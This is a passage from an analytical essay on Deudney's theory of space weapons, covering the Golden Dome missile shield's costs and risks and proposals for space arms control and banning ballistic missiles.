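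The estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions. The low Russian figure includes interceptions up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads may already have escaped. The figure of 1,600 is based on a system that fires automatically and sends only one interceptor at each missile, whereas CBO allowed for two shots.

Lair and colleagues infer that CBO also assumed a reaction time of about 15 seconds, which would leave people practically no time to decide. They warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch. An interceptor that fires automatically is a less dangerous version of the automatic devices Deudney projected in 1983. Shooting down the wrong rocket would be far less terrible than launching a nuclear missile by mistake, but in a crisis it could still lead to fighting.

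### Golden Dome as a test

CBO estimated that a system meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ, the interceptors account for $743 billion, partly because air resistance would bring each one down after about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades would take roughly 30,000 satellites at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would not save much, since CBO already assumed low launch prices and launches made up less than 5 percent of the interceptor layer's cost. Defense One (2026) reported that the system would cost $448 billion without the interceptors.

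General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside analysts do not understand his design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) on the design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile defence expert, also questioned CBO's assumptions. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO's analysts do not know what Golden Dome will cost and, to their credit, admit it.

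The programme's aims are now narrower than those in the original order. In September 2026, Guetlein said it would prioritise stopping an attack by a country such as North Korea or a surprise strike on American leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing defences, and the second should follow by 2035. The Arms Control Association reports that twelve contractors have passed ground tests of interceptor technology, and flight tests begin in 2027.

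Supporters argue that the threat has outgrown current defences. The Atlantic Council points to North Korea's growing force of intercontinental missiles. General Chance Saltzman, head of the Space Force, told reporters that rivals had "already put interceptors in space", but a spokesperson later said he meant a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm and anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or the air. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, takes a middle position, arguing that Golden Dome could offer limited protection against smaller states and reassure allies, but might upset deterrence with Russia and China unless the United States limits what it deploys.

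Critics doubt that Golden Dome will work even on a modest scale. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They add that even a limited strike by either country might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, along with sophisticated decoys.

Deudney made his predictions about orbital weapons before Golden Dome existed, so applying them to the programme is an inference. If the critics are right, the programme will not let the United States rule the planet. That undercuts Dolman's plan, but it also makes Deudney's world sovereign less likely, at least by this route, and the danger would then come from the attempt to gain such control.

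A missile shield that Russia could easily overwhelm today might still worry it. Suppose Russia has 300 missiles and an American first strike leaves 15. A shield that can stop ten missiles would barely weaken an attack with all 300, but it could stop most of a retaliation with the remaining 15. Russian planners also have to consider how capable the shield might be by 2035, because new missiles take years to build.

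The effect on stability depends as much on how Russia and China respond as on whether they do. Lair and colleagues consider faster-burning missiles and extra decoys fairly harmless to stability, but lasers, space mines and nuclear weapons in orbit dangerous. They also cite a 1990 estimate that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors, though current Russian and Chinese weapons are probably much more expensive than those assumed in the study.

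Events so far are consistent with both Deudney's and Dolman's arguments. In 2024, Deudney wrote that states were rapidly turning new technology in orbit into weapons. In 2017, Russia tested a missile that gives each warhead its own small engine, and in 2024 American officials disclosed the alleged nuclear anti-satellite programme. Both came before Golden Dome, so it cannot have caused them. They may have been responses to earlier American defences, as Deudney's argument would suggest, or signs that weapons were coming to space whatever the United States did, as Dolman expected. A Russian or Chinese attempt to disrupt the interceptor constellation during construction would be better evidence for Deudney, but the constellation does not exist yet.

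American politics may stop the interceptors first. Guetlein told lawmakers that he would not put them into production if they proved unaffordable. In September 2026, the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide the additional $18 billion Trump had requested for Golden Dome. That November, Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reported the former official's warning, which cited the expected cost, partisan disputes and the programme's close association with Trump.

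## Deudney's proposals for arms control in space

Deudney wants governments to limit space weapons by treaty, and he thinks they have already done so with some success. In the 2016 interview, he called nuclear arms control, "to a first approximation", the control of space weapons. The main treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the vehicles that carry warheads, especially ballistic missiles, and the places where states could put weapons, but included little about the warheads themselves. If ballistic missiles are space weapons, most of these treaties limited space weapons.

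| Agreement | What it limited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range ballistic missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | Ended by US withdrawal in 2002 |
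| SALT II (1979) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended by US withdrawal in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | The same, at lower levels | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I fits Deudney's description best because it froze the number of missile launchers and did not limit bombers. The ABM Treaty also fits, under either meaning of "space weapon", because it banned space-based components, as The New York Review of Books noted during the debate over President Reagan's missile shield. The INF Treaty fits less well because it covered land-based cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones, according to the Acronym Institute. Cruise missiles made up about a fifth of the 2,692 missiles the two sides destroyed.

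START I also limited bombers, but more leniently than missiles. It counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, and New START counted every heavy bomber this way. This suggests that the negotiators, like Deudney, worried more about fast weapons than slow ones. They also had a practical reason to concentrate on missiles, because satellites could count silos and submarine launch tubes but not warheads in storage.

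In the 2024 chapter, Deudney goes further and writes that nuclear arms control has never directly controlled nuclear weapons. That is too strong, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts who may have the weapons, regardless of how they are delivered. McKenna also thinks Deudney separates restraint from deterrence too sharply, since the SALT negotiators wanted to preserve each side's ability to retaliate. Their treaties may have made nuclear war less likely by protecting some ballistic missiles while limiting others.

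### Strengthening the Outer Space Treaty

Deudney would keep the Outer Space Treaty and extend it. He argues that the superpowers accepted its ban on national claims to the Moon because, in 1967, neither knew which would land first, so each gave up its own claim to prevent the other's. McKenna thinks this overstates the rivalry. President Eisenhower had proposed most of the treaty's main rules to the United Nations in 1960, while both superpowers were also putting forward plans for general disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the Moon.

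Eisenhower's proposal also included international checks on launches, which the final treaty left out. States may visit one another's bases on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. This makes it hard to settle the American allegation that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for orbit. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on such weapons.

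The treaty also has large gaps. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, so the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome would be legal. McKenna notes that the US Defense Department reads the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit as covering only those that complete a full orbit, which would allow a nuclear weapon to travel most of the way around the Earth before coming down.

Russia and China have proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space. Koplow (2021), in *Apes on a Treadmill in Space*, criticizes their draft for omitting ground-based anti-satellite weapons and for having no means of verification. American officials have also objected that a space weapon is hard to define, since a satellite that can grab another to repair it can also disable it. Deudney's wish to restrict anti-satellite weapons as well would deal with the omission, but not with the problems of verification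 and definition.

### Anti-satellite tests and international inspection

Tests of anti-satellite weapons are easier to limit than possession, because a missile that hits a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. Russia's test in November 2021 produced at least 1,500 pieces, according to Perkovich's review in Issues in Science and Technology. But inspectors could not establish that a country had no anti-satellite weapons, because some missile-defence interceptors can also hit satellites. The US Navy used one to destroy a failing American satellite in 2008.

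Distinguishing a ban on possession from a ban on destructive tests helps with a Cold War disagreement over anti-satellite weapons. Garwin and Pike argued in *Space weapons* that an effective ban on these weapons was feasible and would serve American interests. The Heritage Foundation's *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival* countered that nobody could verify such a ban and that the Soviet Union would evade it. This objection is strong against a ban on possession but much weaker against a ban on destructive tests.

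Koplow gives two reasons why arms control could work better in space than it did for nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China had conducted only 61 anti-satellite tests by 2021, compared with 1,790 nuclear tests, so the technology was less entrenched. Retaliation is also a poor deterrent for the United States, which depends on satellites more than its rivals do and would lose more if both sides attacked them. This dependence gives the United States a reason to want limits, but it also gives its rivals a reason to keep the weapons. American and Soviet negotiators held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1977 and 1979 without reaching an agreement.

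In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to encourage other states to make the same promise, with Russia and China among those opposed. The promise is not a treaty, and it does not cover lasers, jammers or satellites that attack other satellites. It would also do little against a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Starfish Prime nuclear test had shown sixty years earlier the damage such a weapon could do.

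Deudney wants international organizations that can verify compliance themselves. *Dark Skies* mentions a UN study of a satellite agency that would give the Security Council its own information. Such an agency would add less information now than in the 1980s, because private companies sell detailed images to almost anyone, but governments might trust its findings more than a rival's.

Deudney would also restrict weapons before anyone builds them. The 2024 chapter revives the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal for "open labs" and suggests that states publish their weapons tests or conduct them only jointly. McKenna replies that new weapons are not always worse, since precise ones may kill fewer civilians, and that people will keep inventing them anyway. A government would also have trouble opening a weapons laboratory without showing its rivals how to defeat the weapons being developed there.

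### Joint science

Deudney hopes that joint projects will make rivals less hostile and also produce knowledge. One of his models is the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which scientists from 67 countries studied the Earth together. He suggests lunar bases, Mars missions and the removal of orbital debris as current projects.

Bowen thinks this reverses cause and effect. In 1975, American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft because relations had already improved. The United States and China began cooperating in space after President Nixon's opening to Beijing, and stopped after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. Americans and Russians have continued to run the International Space Station together since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but their cooperation has not restored good relations.

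The Geophysical Year itself gives mixed evidence. Both superpowers planned satellites as contributions to it, and the Soviet satellite, Sputnik, set off the space race. But the Geophysical Year also led to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which the twelve countries doing research in Antarctica banned military activity there and allowed one another to inspect their stations. The treaty is the best example of what Deudney hopes for, though Antarctica was an easier case than orbit because it had little military value and none of the twelve had to give up weapons they relied on.

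### Who should be able to move an asteroid?

The most ambitious joint project Deudney proposes is asteroid defence. Members of his proposed consortium would check that no government or company was building or using a deflection system alone.

The United States has already tested asteroid deflection on its own. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and changed its speed by roughly 3 millimetres per second. Small changes in speed are enough to deflect an asteroid if they are made early. A change of 1 centimetre per second, made ten years before a collision, would move an asteroid by at least 3,000 kilometres, about half the Earth's radius.

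The same arithmetic suggests that an asteroid would make a poor weapon for most purposes. An attacker would have to find one that was already going to pass very close to the Earth, steer it accurately towards a particular country and then wait years while astronomers around the world tracked it. Milligan points out that other states could use similar technology to push it away, and suggests that the danger might be greatest only for a limited period. He still agrees with Deudney that the technology should be regulated.

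McKenna's objection that a member might break the agreement remains serious. If the consortium owned the only deflection spacecraft and one member seized them, the others might have no spacecraft ready to undo the damage. If several members kept their own, they could respond more easily, but there would be more spacecraft to misuse. The consortium could split control of each mission among several states, but one of them could then block a deflection that was needed.

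### Zero ballistic missiles

The proposal that follows most directly from Deudney's argument is to abolish ballistic missiles, an idea that did not originate with him. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that their countries eliminate their ballistic missiles within ten years. Gorbachev wanted to abolish all strategic weapons and to confine work on Reagan's missile shield to the laboratory. Reagan would not accept that restriction, and the summit ended without an agreement.

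Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations revived the idea in *Zero ballistic missiles* (1992), which Deudney cites. Frye argued that the end of the Cold War and the spread of missiles to more countries had made it plausible. The same year, he moderated a hearing on a draft treaty, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting Zero Ballistic Missiles* (1992). Under the draft:

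- The United States and Russia would begin by destroying half of their missiles of every type.
- Other states with missiles would promise to eliminate them once the states that threatened them did so too.
- States without missiles would agree not to acquire any.
- A new international agency would carry out inspections.
- Any member could withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were at risk.

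Bombers, cruise missiles and civilian space launchers would remain. The draft did not set a minimum range, but one of its authors suggested 100 kilometres for the Middle East.

Deudney's recommendation, as Perkovich quotes it, covers ballistic missiles "for the delivery of nuclear weapons". Perkovich objects that states increasingly build ballistic missiles for conventional warheads. Since Perkovich wrote, Russia has fired many at Ukraine and Iran has fired hundreds at Israel. States would more easily accept a ban on only nuclear-armed missiles, but a government watching a missile approach cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear. To remove the fear of sudden nuclear attack, the ban would have to include conventional missiles of the same range.

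The gain in warning time would be large, but smaller than a comparison of missiles with bombers suggests. A ballistic missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away can hit its target in about 12 minutes, while a cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour would take two and a quarter hours. But a cruise missile can fly so low that the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar on a 20-metre mast would first detect one flying at 50 metres when it was about 48 kilometres away, giving three minutes' warning. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect it from about 420 kilometres, giving nearly half an hour. States would therefore have to limit cruise missiles or keep radar aircraft in the air to get most of the benefit.

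### Hidden missiles and space rockets

Frye (1996) argued in *Banning Ballistic Missiles* that a ban would be technically far simpler than a missile defence. Inspectors already had experience from the INF Treaty and START I. No state could hide the testing and production of a large missile force for long, and without tests, missiles would gradually become unreliable.

Old missiles in storage are a harder problem. Richard Joseph, a former official in Reagan's missile defence programme, told the 1992 hearing that an existing missile power could hide a hundred in a shed. Jeremy Stone, the federation's president, replied that the other side would still have bombers, so a few hidden missiles would give the cheater little advantage. This is true only if the bombers survive. The United States keeps its nuclear bombers at a few bases, and a dozen hidden missiles might destroy most of them on the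 ground. Stone suggested putting cruise missiles on submarines as insurance, which would make small-scale cheating much less useful.

Space launchers could also allow a state to rebuild its missile force. A country could keep its factories and engineers busy with civilian rockets, then withdraw from the treaty and fit the rockets with warheads. The physicist Philip Morrison suggested looking for heat shields, because warheads need them to survive the return through the atmosphere and most satellites do not. John Pike, the federation's space policy director, answered that a country could test everything except the warhead by launching satellites. He also expected companies to start bringing small capsules back from orbit. The American company Varda has landed several since 2024, and the US Air Force has used its capsules to study re-entry.

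Frye proposed inspecting payloads before launch, with devices that could detect a re-entry vehicle without revealing a company's secrets. Joseph doubted that governments would allow this for spy satellites. Inspection would also be much more work today, since SpaceX alone launched Falcon rockets more than 130 times in 2024.

But not every launcher would make a useful missile. A rocket that burns liquid oxygen needs a large launch site and fuelling shortly before launch, so a converted Falcon would be easy to find and slow to fire. Solid-fuel launchers are more worrying, especially those that fit on a truck. A treaty could ban mobile solid-fuel launchers and limit the other solid-fuel ones, which would interfere with only a small part of the space industry.

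Frye's proposals for enforcement fit less well with Deudney's ideas. Frye argued that a ban would make it more legitimate to attack the missile factories of states that refused to comply. A treaty that strong countries enforced by bombing weaker ones would look much more like a hierarchy than the mutual restraint Deudney wants. Frye's proposal that the nuclear powers take warheads off their missiles and store them under mutual surveillance, so that nobody could rearm without giving the others time to respond, is closer to Deudney's ideas.

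### Would the major powers agree?

Abolishing ballistic missiles would weaken some countries more than others. In 1992, the federation estimated that the United States would keep 4,600 warheads on bombers, compared with 1,900 for Russia and the other former Soviet republics. Frye acknowledged that some Russian analysts opposed a ban because Russia could not afford to replace its missiles with aircraft and cruise missiles. He hoped that savings on missiles would pay for more bombers.

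This imbalance supports an objection by Havercroft and Duvall, whom McKenna cites. They argue that the cooperative order Deudney wants would leave the United States dominant in space. A ban on anti-satellite weapons would protect American satellites more than anyone else's, and a ban on ballistic missiles would leave the United States with the stronger air force. Deudney could reply that American dominance is less dangerous if nobody can launch a sudden nuclear attack. Russia and China would still need a reason to sign, such as limits on American bombers, cruise missiles and missile defences.

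The major powers are currently moving in the other direction. McKenna cites an estimate that the United States will spend $1.7 trillion over three decades modernizing its nuclear forces, and considers abolition very unlikely in the near future. The Arms Control Association's *Going Ballistic?* had concluded, more moderately, that it was too early for a complete ban on missiles, but that leading countries could begin by reconsidering how much they relied on them.

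Milligan doubts there is any political route to the kind of relinquishment Deudney wants. He is writing mostly about space expansion, but he compares it with nuclear weapons and argues that even a tenfold increase in the risk would not make up for the lack of a route. The INF Treaty is the best counterexample. The Reykjavik summit collapsed in October 1986, but the same two leaders signed the treaty fourteen months later, abolishing a whole class of missiles. Few people had expected this, so the lack of a visible route today does not prove that none will appear. But the agreement depended heavily on who was in power, and it lasted only until 2019.

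Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, thinks treaties between sovereign states will not be enough. He wants a federal world government that would grow gradually out of the United Nations and handle only problems that countries cannot solve separately. Crawford points out that Deudney himself wrote in 2018 that global threats "almost certainly require" some form of substantial world government. The two differ mainly over whether such a government needs central authority. Crawford's federation could deal with a state that broke its promises, while Deudney's plan is weak on this point. But Crawford's solution is harder to achieve, because countries that will not let inspectors look inside a rocket are even less likely to accept a government above their own.

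Deudney once expected that the use of nuclear weapons would push governments to adopt his programme, but by 2016 he was less confident that "the deluge will lead to the covenant". If nuclear use would instead lead to further arms racing, as he came to fear, governments have to adopt the programme before a nuclear attack, when they feel the least pressure to do so.

In 2024, Deudney called the prospects for new arms control dim, but suggested that countries without nuclear weapons could start building parts of the new order and then press the nuclear powers to join. The federation's draft treaty relied on similar pressure, since more than 150 countries had no ballistic missiles and could have signed at once. The closest test of this approach so far is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. More than 70 countries have joined it, but no nuclear power has.
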